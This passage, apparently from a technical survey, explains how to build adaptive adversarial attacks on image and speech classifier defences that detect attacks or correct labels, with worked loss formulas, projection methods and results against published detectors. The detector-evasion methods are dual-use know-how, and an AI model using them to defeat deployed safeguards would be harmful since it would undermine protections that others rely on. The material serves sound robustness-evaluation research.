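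For a second-stage defence, this means attacking the scores behind the final label. Let $s(x)_i$ be the score that the second stage gives to class $i$, so that $G(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The task loss is the margin loss applied to these scores:

$$L_{\text{task}}(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} s(x')_i - s(x')_y$$

Ties aside, it is positive exactly when the final label is wrong, so every success has a higher loss than every failure. If $g$ uses only the logits, the chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

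$$\nabla_{x'} L_{\text{task}} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z L_{\text{task}}$$

The first factor describes how the pixels affect the logits, and an oblivious attacker already uses it. The second describes how the logits affect the final scores, and an attacker must know $g$ to compute it. Standard machine-learning software computes the product automatically. For the two-layer logit corrector, the extra computation per step would be small compared with running the base classifier.

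The invented system fits this form if its second stage swaps the two highest logits whenever the highest exceeds 10. The logits (4, 14, 1) then become final scores of (14, 4, 1), which give a task loss of −10. The task loss is +3 for (4, 7, 1) and +8 for (11, 3, 1), so both successful attacks rank above the failed one without a bonus that needs tuning.

The task loss also gives a more useful gradient. At (4, 14, 1), the base loss pushes the class 2 logit up and the class 1 logit down, which makes the correction more secure. The task loss pushes both the other way. If the two logits move at the same rate, they reach (8, 10, 1), where the top logit no longer exceeds 10 and the final label becomes 2. A real attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels, and may not be able to move each logit so freely.

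Even with a consistent loss, PGD may miss some successful attacks. From the clean logits (6, 3, 1), following the task loss lowers the class 1 logit. Raising that logit above 10 would also work, but small steps would never get there because the switch at 10 does not affect the gradient until the attack has crossed it. Several random starting points may help, as may an attack that needs only the outputs.

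Many attackers maximise cross-entropy on the final scores instead of the margin. This is usually a good substitute, but *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) points out that cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the classification error, so maximising it can fail to produce an adversarial example even at the optimum. For example, with the true class listed first, final probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give the right label with a loss of 1.08, while 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01 give the wrong label with a loss of 0.80. A high enough loss does guarantee a wrong final label. With $K$ classes, a correct label requires a true-class probability of at least $1/K$, so any loss above $\log K$, or about 2.3 for ten classes, is enough. Cross-entropy on the base classifier gives no such guarantee, because the second stage may correct the label however high the loss is.

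Attacks on the full system have often succeeded where more elaborate ones had failed. Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, runs the classifier on each blend and averages the logits. In its original evaluation, it kept 63.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an oblivious attack and roughly 57 per cent under an adaptive attack that averaged several finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending and averaging steps, which reduced accuracy to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent of the base classifier alone.

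AID-purifier's designers had also tried an adaptive attack, using a weighted mix of the classification loss and the output of the network that detects attacks. It was no more effective than an oblivious attack. Croce and colleagues dropped the detector term and attacked the classification after purification, using an approximate gradient for the purifier. This produced the 43.8 per cent given above, compared with the 52.65 per cent the designers had reported.

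The quality of the gradient matters too. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computed full gradients through a defence that repairs pictures with a generative model. Under this attack, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.08 per cent, compared with 54.90 per cent in the original evaluation, which used approximate gradients.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between attacks that target the base classifier and attacks that target the final label. It defends CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a dog". ATAC flips and rotates the picture to make five altered copies and measures how each copy's embedding differs from the original's. If the five differences point in similar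 directions, ATAC treats the picture as attacked and shifts its embedding along the average difference.

Su and Balogh designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC with full knowledge of the defence. "Avoid" raises the loss of undefended CLIP while making the five differences disagree, so that ATAC makes no correction. "Lure" makes the differences agree, which triggers the correction, and raises the loss of the corrected output. ATAC's average accuracy over six datasets at 4/255 was 76.67 per cent under ordinary PGD, 24.25 per cent under Avoid and 7.21 per cent under Lure.

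Lure includes a term for agreement as well as a task loss, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to the choice of target. Su and Balogh suggest that Avoid is weaker because its two aims conflict: raising CLIP's loss tends to align the five differences, which triggers the correction.

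## How are the task term and the base-model term combined?

Many adaptive attacks use a combined loss, which joins a task term and a base-model term. The task term measures how wrong the final label is, and the base-model term measures how wrong, or how unusual, the base classifier's output is. For example, Lure, the stronger of Su and Balogh's two attacks on ATAC, joins a loss on the corrected output to a term that triggers the correction.

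Most experiments on combined losses concern detectors, where the attacker needs both terms because the picture must fool the classifier and also escape the detector. Against a defence that recovers the true label, the attacker only needs the final label to be wrong. An attacker who had a consistent task loss and could optimise it perfectly would gain nothing from a base-model term. The term is useful only because PGD optimises imperfectly and may miss pictures that would succeed.

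### When a base-model term helps

The base-model term is most clearly useful when the task term is flat. If the second stage outputs a label without scores, the task gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the base classifier's logits still vary with the pixels. The attacker can at least change the image by raising the base loss, and can check the final label after every step.

Saturation is a milder form of the same problem. If the second stage gives the true class a probability of 0.999999, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to that class's score is about one millionth, and rounding may erase it. The attacker should first try the margin loss on the scores before the softmax, because its gradient doesn't shrink like this. If the second stage is random, its gradient is noisy, and a deterministic base classifier can supply a steadier direction. The attack can also start with the base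 loss to move the picture out of a region where the second stage's output barely changes.

However, a base-model term hurts the attack when it steers the search away from the images that would fool the defence. In the previous section's invented system, for example, an image with logits (11, 3, 1) fools the defence by making the base classifier more confident in the right answer.

The term can also use up the perturbation budget. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste". Its example is an image that evades the detector by a wide margin but is still classified correctly.

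### The weighted sum

The most common combined loss is a weighted sum, which the attacker maximises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w\, L_{\text{base}}$$

Here both terms are margin losses. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the task loss from the previous section, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is its counterpart for the base classifier's logits, positive when the base label is wrong. A positive $w$ pushes the base classifier towards a wrong label, and a negative $w$ makes it more confident in the right one, as (11, 3, 1) requires. If $L_{\text{base}}$ instead measures how unusual the output looks, the attacker usually wants it low and makes $w$ negative. Many papers minimise the loss, which reverses these signs.

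The invented system shows how a positive weight can ruin an attack. Its second stage swaps the two highest logits whenever the highest exceeds 10. At (4, 14, 1), where class 1 is the true class, the task term is $z_1 - z_2 = -10$ and the base term is $z_2 - z_1 = 10$. The sum is

$$L = (1 - w)(z_1 - z_2)$$

With $w = 0.5$ the gradient still points the right way. With $w = 1$ the two terms cancel and PGD has no gradient to follow. With $w = 2$ the gradient points the wrong way, as it does for the base loss alone.

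The attacker can prevent this by capping the base margin, replacing $L_{\text{base}}$ with $\min(L_{\text{base}}, \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is a small positive number such as 1. The base margin of 10 is above the cap, so the base term is constant there and the gradient comes from the task term alone, whatever the weight. The cap doesn't help the attacker reach (11, 3, 1), because the base margin there is −8 and the base term still penalises that point if its weight is positive.

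It also helps to start with a small weight, because PGD for the maximum-change norm uses only the signs of the gradient. Where the task gradient is exactly zero, every positive $w$ produces the same step, so a weight of 0.001 moves the picture as fast as a weight of 10. Once the task gradient is nonzero again, a small weight rarely changes its signs, but a large one often does.

### Different scales and opposing gradients

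A weight is hard to choose when the two gradients differ greatly in size. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the cross-entropy gradient is often $10^{-5}$ or smaller when a classifier is confident and can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are almost tied. The margin loss gradient tends to vary by at most a factor of ten.

At the invented logits (6, 3, 1), the cross-entropy gradient for the true class's logit is about −0.05. At (16, 3, 1), it is about −0.0000026, some 20,000 times smaller. The margin gradient for the same logit is −1 at both points. A weight that balances cross-entropy against another term for one picture may therefore not work for the next. PGD's sign function doesn't solve the problem, because PGD applies it after adding the gradients, when the larger one has already determined most of the signs.

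This can happen even within a single loss. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) splits the margin loss into two terms, one for the highest wrong logit and one for the true logit. In its toy example, the gradients of the two terms point in opposite directions and the true-logit term dominates, so the attack moves toward a point that the classifier still labels correctly.

One remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before adding them:

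$$d = \frac{\nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{task}}\|} + w\, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{base}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{base}}\|}$$

Dividing a gradient by its length can magnify rounding errors when the gradient is almost zero. Another remedy is GradNorm, a multi-task training method that adjusts the weights of the loss terms during training.

Gradients of equal length can still point in conflicting directions. Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, the task gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the base gradient is $(-3, 1)$. For a small step, the change in the task term is proportional to the dot product of the step with $(1, 0)$, which is the step's first entry.

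- The plain sum is $(-2, 1)$. Following it lowers the task term, although it raises the base term.
- The weighted sum is $(1 - 3w, w)$. It raises the task term only if $w$ is below 1/3.
- The normalised sum with $w = 1$ is about $(0.05, 0.32)$. It raises the task term, but only just.
- The base gradient minus its component along the task gradient is $(-3, 1) + 3\,(1, 0) = (0, 1)$. This projected gradient leaves the task term unchanged to first order, which means that only the curvature of the loss can change it.

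The limit of 1/3 applies only at this point, and the gradients change as the picture changes. On CIFAR-10, *A Few Large Shifts* measured the cosine between two gradients, one for fooling the classifier and one for lowering the reconstruction-error score of a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers. A cosine of −1 means that the gradients point in opposite directions. The median was −0.03 on clean pictures and −0.76 on pictures that PGD had already pushed to a wrong label, where 99.8 per cent of the cosines were negative.

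A weight that seems harmless at the start of an attack may therefore cause trouble near the end. Bryniarski and colleagues argued in 2021 that a weight must work at both points, and that in the worst case no single value does.

### Searching for a weight

The attacker usually runs the whole attack at several values of the weight $w$ and counts it as successful on a picture if any run succeeds. This weight sweep is stronger than using the single weight that works best on average, because different pictures may need different weights, but each extra value requires another full run.

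For some attacks, a binary search for the right weight on each picture takes less computation. Carlini and Wagner's attack balances misclassification against the size of the perturbation, so the attacker can lower the penalty on size when the attack fails and raise it when the attack succeeds. The attacker can use a detector's output in a similar way, putting more weight on evasion if the picture is mislabelled but detected, and more on misclassification if it is undetected but still correctly labelled.

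When a defence recovers labels, the attacker can't tell from a failed attack whether $w$ was too high or too low, because the final label is right in both cases. The attacker therefore has to try a range of values, preferably spaced by factors of ten. The range should include zero, which is the plain task attack, and some negative values for cases like (11, 3, 1).

With a detector, a sweep can fail at every weight even if a successful picture exists and the optimiser is perfect. Suppose that an attacker can reach only three pictures, and needs both a positive misclassification score and a positive evasion score:

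| Picture | Misclassification | Evasion | Weighted sum | Sum with both scores capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | $10 - w$ | $1 - w$ |
| B | −1 | 10 | $-1 + 10w$ | $-1 + w$ |
| C | 1 | 1 | $1 + w$ | $1 + w$ |

Only C succeeds. Its sum exceeds A's only if $w$ is above 4.5 and B's only if $w$ is below 2/9, so no weight selects it. With caps, every positive weight selects C. A label-recovery defence does not have this problem, because a consistent task loss with $w = 0$ always ranks successes above failures. If the attack fails at $w = 0$, either no successful picture exists or the optimiser did not find one.

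*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether an object detector and a segmentation model agree. The paper's adaptive attack weights agreement by $\beta$ and the two models' losses by $1 - \beta$, partly because the losses have different scales. According to the paper, a high $\beta$ can weaken the attack and a low one can leave the outputs inconsistent. The consistency score was 0.1 when the attack targeted only the object detector and 0.52 under the adaptive attack, which still greatly reduced both models' accuracy.

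*GeoDetect* (2026) also weights its detector term, but *USAD* (2026) does not. *USAD* tests pictures in batches, and its adaptive attack subtracts a single detection statistic for the whole batch from the sum of the individual classification losses. Unless that statistic grows with the batch, its influence on each picture probably shrinks as the batch gets larger. Without a weight, the balance between the two terms would then depend on the batch size rather than on a deliberate choice.

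### Switching between the terms

An attacker can avoid the weight by working on one condition at a time. Bryniarski and colleagues call their version selective gradient descent. Let $L_f$ be the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label $t$, and let $D$ be the detector's score, both of which the attacker wants to lower. Each step follows

$$d = \begin{cases} -\nabla L_f & \text{if } f(x') \neq t \\ -\nabla D & \text{if } f(x') = t \end{cases}$$

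The attack targets the classifier until the label is $t$, then the detector, and returns to the classifier if the label changes back, so no step targets a condition that already holds. But if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step may undo the one before, and the attack can move back and forth across the classifier's boundary.

A small safety margin reduces this problem. Tramèr and colleagues used one against the version of the defence that has a separate base classifier as well as a detector for each class. That system rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The designers' own attack also switched objectives once the base label was wrong, and then maximised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. That could raise the score for "dog" while the base classifier was predicting "lorry", which did nothing to prevent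 rejection.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class $t$ and used

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m_t$ is the logit of class $t$ minus the highest other logit, and $h_t$ is the score from that class's detector. The attack targets the detector only when class $t$ leads by at least $\kappa$, so the next step is less likely to lose the label. The attack ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5 per cent of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 per cent. The new attack changed the targets as well as the switch, so the drop can't be attributed to the switch alone.

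An attacker needs to change the rule before using it on a label-recovery defence. If copied directly, the rule would fool the base classifier first and then attack the second stage. It would never search for (11, 3, 1), and it would return to the base loss whenever the base label became right again, even if the right base label was helping to make the final label wrong. A better rule uses the base loss only while the task gradient is close to zero, and stops as soon as the final label is wrong. An attacker can also replace the abrupt switch with a smooth weight, as Yu and colleagues do in DAWA.

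### Running the losses in sequence

A sequential attack switches losses at preset steps, regardless of the current image. The attacker might run 20 steps on the base loss, then 80 on the task loss, starting from the image the first phase produced. The final steps don't use the base-model term, so it cannot oppose the task term when the attack is close to success.

Evidence from classifiers without a second stage suggests that the order of the loss terms matters. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) modifies the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. The modified attack uses cross-entropy for a short initial phase, then a margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The results below are for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255.

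| Loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28 |
| Scaled margin throughout | 68.23 |
| Cross-entropy, then scaled margin | 67.67 |
| Scaled margin, then cross-entropy | 69.55 |

The same order was best on the other models tested with all four. A targeted attack that tried several wrong classes reached 67.29 per cent on this model but took about seven times as long.

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used more stages. The attack first lowers the probability of the true class, then raises that of the leading wrong class by suppressing the other wrong classes one after another. Each stage starts from the previous stage's result, and the cycle repeats. Across five adversarially trained defences, the attack caused an average error rate 1.57 percentage points higher than the stronger of AutoAttack's two PGD variants did.

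These gains are modest, and both attacks switch between two measures of the same goal. In a label-recovery defence the two phases may have opposite goals, so the second phase needs enough steps to undo the first. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a pixel value needs eight steps to cross its allowed range. The attacker should also run the task loss alone from a fresh start, in case the first phase leads away from successful adversarial examples.

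Running several attacks one after another is a different technique. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that searches over attack algorithms, their settings and their losses. The tool picks the best attack it finds, removes the pictures on which that attack succeeds, and searches for another attack on the rest. Each attack starts again from the original picture, so a later attack can't get stuck because an earlier one went badly. Compared with AutoAttack, the tool found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples on 10 of 24 defended models, and did about as well or slightly better on the others.

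*MOS-Attack* (2025) also avoids asking one picture to satisfy every loss, by optimising a set of adversarial examples together against several losses.

### Projecting one gradient off the other

Bryniarski and colleagues designed orthogonal projected gradient descent to stop the selective attack from undoing its own work. It still chooses one condition at a time, but removes the part of the step that would disturb the other:

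$$d = \begin{cases} -\left(\nabla L_f - \dfrac{\nabla L_f \cdot \nabla D}{\|\nabla D\|^2}\, \nabla D\right) & \text{if } f(x') \neq t \\[2ex] -\left(\nabla D - \dfrac{\nabla D \cdot \nabla L_f}{\|\nabla L_f\|^2}\, \nabla L_f\right) & \text{if } f(x') = t \end{cases}$$

At each step, the attacker computes both gradients and checks the classifier's label. If the label is not yet $t$, the attacker subtracts from the classifier's gradient its projection onto the detector's gradient, so the step lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. If the label is $t$, the attacker swaps the gradients' roles, so the step lowers the detector's score and leaves the classifier's loss unchanged to first order. After the step, the attacker returns the picture to the allowed set.

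They ran the attack on four detectors, none of which recovers a label. The first was the trapdoor defence from *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The second, Dense Layer Analysis, uses the network's internal activations. The third, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, compares the classifier with a copy that is given a transformed picture. The fourth was a steganalysis detector, which checks for unnatural relations between neighbouring pixels. The steganalysis test used ImageNet, and the other three used CIFAR-10.

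The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped a detector set to flag 5 per cent of clean pictures. The budgets are measured in the maximum-change (L∞) norm.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.031 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 37.4 | 100 | 100 |
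| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | not run | 98.8 | not run | 100 |

At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the orthogonal attack defeated all four detectors every time. It still succeeded on 62 to 98.4 per cent of pictures when the detectors were set to flag half of all clean ones. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because the researchers rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of the original classifier.

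Projection did not always improve on switching. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack, which uses switching, succeeded more than twice as often as projection. The experiments show that the original evaluations were far too weak, but they don't show that a weighted sum would have failed, because they didn't test a carefully tuned one. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying the attack blindly to new defences.

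A possible drawback is that the projection also removes helpful components. If the task gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the base gradient is $(3, 1)$, following the base gradient raises both terms, but the projection reduces it to $(0, 1)$. PCGrad, a method from multi-task training, projects only when the gradients conflict. It removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other, then averages the results. For the conflicting pair $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$, the adjusted gradients are $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average is $(0.05, 0.65)$, which raises both terms. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that with three or more objectives, PCGrad's single round of projections does not guarantee a conflict-free direction.

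An attacker does not need to treat the two terms equally when attacking a label-recovery defence. The attacker can keep the whole task gradient and add only the projected base gradient, which gives $(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)$. The task term then rises as fast as it would under the task gradient alone. The base term falls, but this does not matter to the attacker if the final label becomes wrong.

PGD's sign function can undo the effect of any of these projections. For example, if the task gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the base gradient is $(-4, 2)$, the projected base gradient is $(-1, 3)$, which is orthogonal to the task gradient. Its signs are $(-1, 1)$, and a step in that direction changes the task term at a rate of $-3 + 1 = -2$, which lowers it. The update that Bryniarski and colleagues give doesn't use the sign function. Anyone who adds projection to ordinary PGD should check that the final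 step still has the intended effect.

Researchers disagree about how much projection helps when the attacker changes pixels. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a clear gain for a printed-style patch optimised against robot-control models that produce an action over several denoising steps. When the attack targeted five of those steps, replacing the summed gradients with PCGrad raised its success rate from 77 to 100 per cent. When it targeted ten steps, the rate rose only from 14.9 to 30.9 per cent, so projection did not remove the most severe conflicts.

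*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) is more sceptical of projection. It studies perturbations that protect pictures from several generative models at once, and suggests that conflicts between such different models are too deep for projection to resolve in pixel space. It also objects to the extra computation. Neither paper tests a second stage that recovers labels.

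### Two cases in which a simpler attack was enough

Some attackers have done better by removing terms than by balancing them. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) proposed a detector with two checks. First, the classifier's probabilities must stay stable when the defender adds random noise to the picture. Second, a gradient attack must be able to change the label within a few steps. A genuine picture tends to pass both checks, while a high-confidence adversarial example passes the first but lies too far from the decision boundary to pass the second.

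The designers tested an adaptive attack with four terms:

$$L = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

$L_1$ is the cross-entropy term for fooling the classifier, and $L_2$ measures stability under noise. $L_3$ and $L_4$ measure how the loss changes after one gradient step, towards other classes and towards the target class. Only $L_1$ has a weight, so the attacker could not balance the other three terms against one another. $L_3$ and $L_4$ also needed approximate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that $L_1$ would dominate and the other terms would have little effect.

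They found a separate fault in the code, which left out PGD's sign function and did not otherwise normalise the gradient, so tiny cross-entropy gradients produced tiny steps. At one budget, the attack succeeded on 8.5 per cent of pictures with cross-entropy and on more than 32 per cent with the margin loss, an unusually large gap. The poor results had at least two possible causes, and retuning $\lambda$ would not have distinguished between them.

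Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss altogether. They had beaten a similar defence by logit mimicry, in which the attacker copies the logits of a genuine picture, but here they tried something new. They made a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$ with 100 ordinary PGD steps and then searched the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)x$$

This line often contains a picture that is stable under noise and still close enough to the boundary. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ was slow, and it sometimes missed this picture because the right value could be below 0.0001. They switched to a binary search, which moves towards the original when the picture is too far from the boundary and towards $x'$ when it is too close. If a picture failed both checks, they made a new $x'$ and started again. The attack reduced accuracy to zero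 on CIFAR-10 and to below 1 per cent on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the pictures.

In the other case, a sum with equal weights worked. The defence protects a speech recogniser by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. If they differ too much, it flags the recording. The designers' adaptive attack minimised

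$$\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\big(L(f(x'), t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the recording, $t$ is the attacker's chosen transcript, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the first part of the altered recording and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the matching start of $t$. Tramèr and colleagues had expected a separate weight for each of the two losses. They decided to add one only if the attack needed it, and it did not.

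The two terms were compatible because both had a fixed target. Suppose the attacker wants the transcript "open the door". The recogniser should transcribe the full recording as the whole phrase, and might have to transcribe its first part as "open the". If the attacker instead matched the first part to the recogniser's current transcript of the full recording, the target would keep changing and the losses would conflict. Tramèr and colleagues also optimised over three lengths of the first part at once, because the defence chooses the length at random.

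Their attack produced the chosen transcript and escaped the detector every time. The median largest change to the sound wave was 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser. The original attack had failed on some recordings even with no limit on the change. As published, it was almost identical to the version that worked, so the weight was probably not the cause of the failures. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an implementation error but could not confirm it because the designers had not released the attack's code.

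### What a failed sweep proves

The current version of *A Few Large Shifts* includes both a weight sweep and an orthogonal attack on its layer-inconsistency detector. In the sweep, the attacker minimises

$$-L_{\text{cls}}(x') + \lambda D(x')$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss and $D$ is the detector's combined score. The attack ran for 50 steps at 8/255 with $\lambda$ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the researchers repeated each run five times. They counted a picture as defended if the classifier labelled it correctly or the detector flagged it. With the detector set to flag 5 per cent of clean pictures, robust accuracy was between 20.72 and 23.39 per cent. The orthogonal attack left it at 33.70 per cent, so an evaluator who had used only the more sophisticated method would have overstated robustness by about 13 points.

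The three weights span only a factor of four, so the best one may lie outside that range. The natural next test is to try smaller and larger weights until the attack gets weaker in both directions. *MIG-COW* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, tests a wider range. It combines a gradient component that several models share with a component specific to each model, and it tries nine weights on the shared component, from 0.1 to 0.9. Success is highest between 0.7 and 0.8. The sweep uses one perturbation budget and 25 steps, so a different setting might favour another weight.

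*A Few Large Shifts* also reports a sweep over $\lambda$ in which the attack largely failed. Against the detector combined with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy was between 93.32 and 93.57 per cent at all three weights. The weights spanned a factor of four, so a poor choice within that range is unlikely to explain the result. The defence may be strong, but all three runs used the same 50 steps, the same kind of random start and the same approximate gradient through part of the detector, and a problem with any of these would have weakened all three attacks.

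The researchers also tried SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, but it queried only the classifier, so it could reveal a problem with the classifier's gradients but not with the detector's. They list stronger attacks on the detector, more restarts and other query-based attacks as future work. Until someone runs these, 93 per cent is only an upper bound on the combined system's robust accuracy.

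## What happened when the noise-based corrector was attacked?

Other researchers have tested one label-recovery defence thoroughly enough to settle how well it resists attack. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) add random noise to a picture and use the resulting shift in the logits to detect an attack and recover the true label. They tested the defence with their own adaptive attack and reported that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". By 2020, two other teams had evaded it almost completely.

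### How noise reveals the original class

The last layer of the base classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum, $z(x)_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the picture, and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$. Let $j = f(x)$ be the label that the base classifier gives, whether right or wrong. The log-odds of another class $k$ against $j$ are

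$$\Delta_{j,k}(x) = z(x)_k - z(x)_j$$

This is the logarithm of $p_k / p_j$, and it is negative because $j$ has the highest logit. Adding noise $\eta$ to the picture shifts the log-odds by

$$r_{j,k}(x, \eta) = \Delta_{j,k}(x + \eta) - \Delta_{j,k}(x) = (w_k - w_j) \cdot \big(\phi(x + \eta) - \phi(x)\big)$$

A positive shift means the noise moved the features towards class $k$ and away from $j$. The shifts are usually small and favour no particular class on a genuine picture, but they tend to favour the original class on an attacked one. Roth and colleagues suggest that an ordinary attack overfits to the exact pixels of one picture, so noise partly undoes the attack.

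Their measurements fit this account. With a budget of 8/255, the distance from an attacked picture to its original was on average only 7.5 per cent of the distance to the nearest other picture in the dataset. Attacked pictures were on average further from the nearest decision boundary than genuine ones (0.37 against 0.27 in Euclidean distance), so closeness to the boundary does not explain the effect. Noise alone rarely restores the right label. As the noise grows, the probability of the true class rises faster than that of any other candidate, but on average it never becomes the highest. The defence therefore uses the direction of the shift and ignores the label of the noisy picture.

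The normal size of a shift depends on the two classes, since a classifier confuses cats with dogs more easily than with lorries. The defence corrects for this by standardising each shift and averaging over the noise:

$$\bar r_{j,k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{r_{j,k}(x, \eta) - \mu_{j,k}}{\sigma_{j,k}}\right]$$

Here $\mu_{j,k}$ and $\sigma_{j,k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shift, computed over many noise samples and over the training pictures whose true class is $j$.

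### From a shift to a corrected label

Each pair of classes has a threshold $\tau_{j,k}$, which the defender sets to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. The defence flags a picture if

$$\max_{k \neq j} \big(\bar r_{j,k}(x) - \tau_{j,k}\big) \geq 0$$

and returns the label

$$G(x) = \arg\max_k \big(\bar r_{j,k}(x) - \tau_{j,k}\big), \quad \text{with } \bar r_{j,j} = \tau_{j,j} = 0$$

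The base label $j$ therefore always scores zero. If no other class reaches its threshold, all the other scores are negative and the corrector keeps the base label.

Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 14 for dog and 1 for lorry, and the average logits under noise are 6, 11 and 1.5. The log-odds of cat against dog rise from −10 to −5, a shift of 5, and the log-odds of lorry against dog rise from −13 to −9.5, a shift of 3.5. If genuine dog pictures have a mean shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for both pairs, the standardised shifts are 4 and 2.5. With both thresholds at 2, cat exceeds its threshold by 2 and lorry by 0.5. The defence therefore flags the picture and returns "cat", although the average logit for dog under noise is still 5 higher than the one for cat.

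Roth and colleagues found that a small trained classifier picks the label more accurately than this rule, especially when several classes are far above their thresholds. For each base label $j$, they trained a logistic regression $C_j$ on PGD examples. It takes the standardised shifts of all the other classes and returns a corrected label. The defence still runs the detection test first and uses $C_j$ only on flagged pictures.

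The full version uses uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths. The defence draws 256 noisy copies for each combination, runs the test on each set and flags the picture by majority vote. A single well-chosen noise source worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster.

### The original results

Roth and colleagues tested three base classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives percentages for the one that was most accurate on clean images, a wide ResNet (a common type of image network). The corrected labels come from the logistic classifier.

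| Pictures | Accuracy without the defence | Flagged | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, strict thresholds | 96.2 | 0.2 | 96.0 |
| PGD, strict thresholds | 2.6 | 99.1 | 92.7 |
| Clean, looser thresholds | 96.2 | 4.5 | 91.7 |
| Defence-aware attack, looser thresholds | 2.8 | 71.4 | 56.0 |

The PGD row reports an oblivious test, and the results barely changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps. The defence also worked against some attacks that the logistic classifier had not trained on. On a smaller seven-layer network, corrected accuracy was 92.9 per cent under a Euclidean version of PGD and 77.9 per cent under C&W. For ImageNet, Roth and colleagues report only detection rates, which were above 99 per cent for all five networks at a budget of 2/255.

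The last row comes from the test in which the attacker knew the defence. The attacker ran PGD on the base classifier's loss, averaged over 100 noisy copies of the picture:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x') = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} L\big(z(x' + \eta_i), y\big)$$

Corrected accuracy fell by more than 36 points. The defenders had also relaxed the thresholds for this test, raising the false-alarm limit from 1 to 5 per cent. So the stricter thresholds would have flagged at most 71.4 per cent of these pictures, and probably fewer.

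The detector missed 28.6 per cent of the pictures, and the base classifier labelled at most 2.8 per cent correctly. If both percentages count every attacked picture, at least 25.8 per cent were both misclassified and undetected. The final error rate was 44 per cent, so the other errors, up to 18.2 percentage points, would have come from pictures that the defence flagged but relabelled wrongly.

The 56.0 per cent would have been a good result if it had held up. In the same paper, an adversarially trained wide ResNet scored 55.2 per cent under ordinary PGD, and its clean accuracy was only 87.3 per cent.

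### Why the defence-aware attack was too weak

Tramèr and colleagues explain the weakness by splitting the average shift, before standardisation, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[r_{j,k}(x, \eta)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z(x + \eta)_k - z(x + \eta)_j\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_j - z(x)_k}_{s_2}$$

The first part, $s_1$, measures sensitivity to noise. It is large and positive if class $k$ often overtakes the base label on noisy copies. The second part, $s_2$, measures confidence as the base label's lead on the picture itself. The attacker needs a wrong label for which the sum is small.

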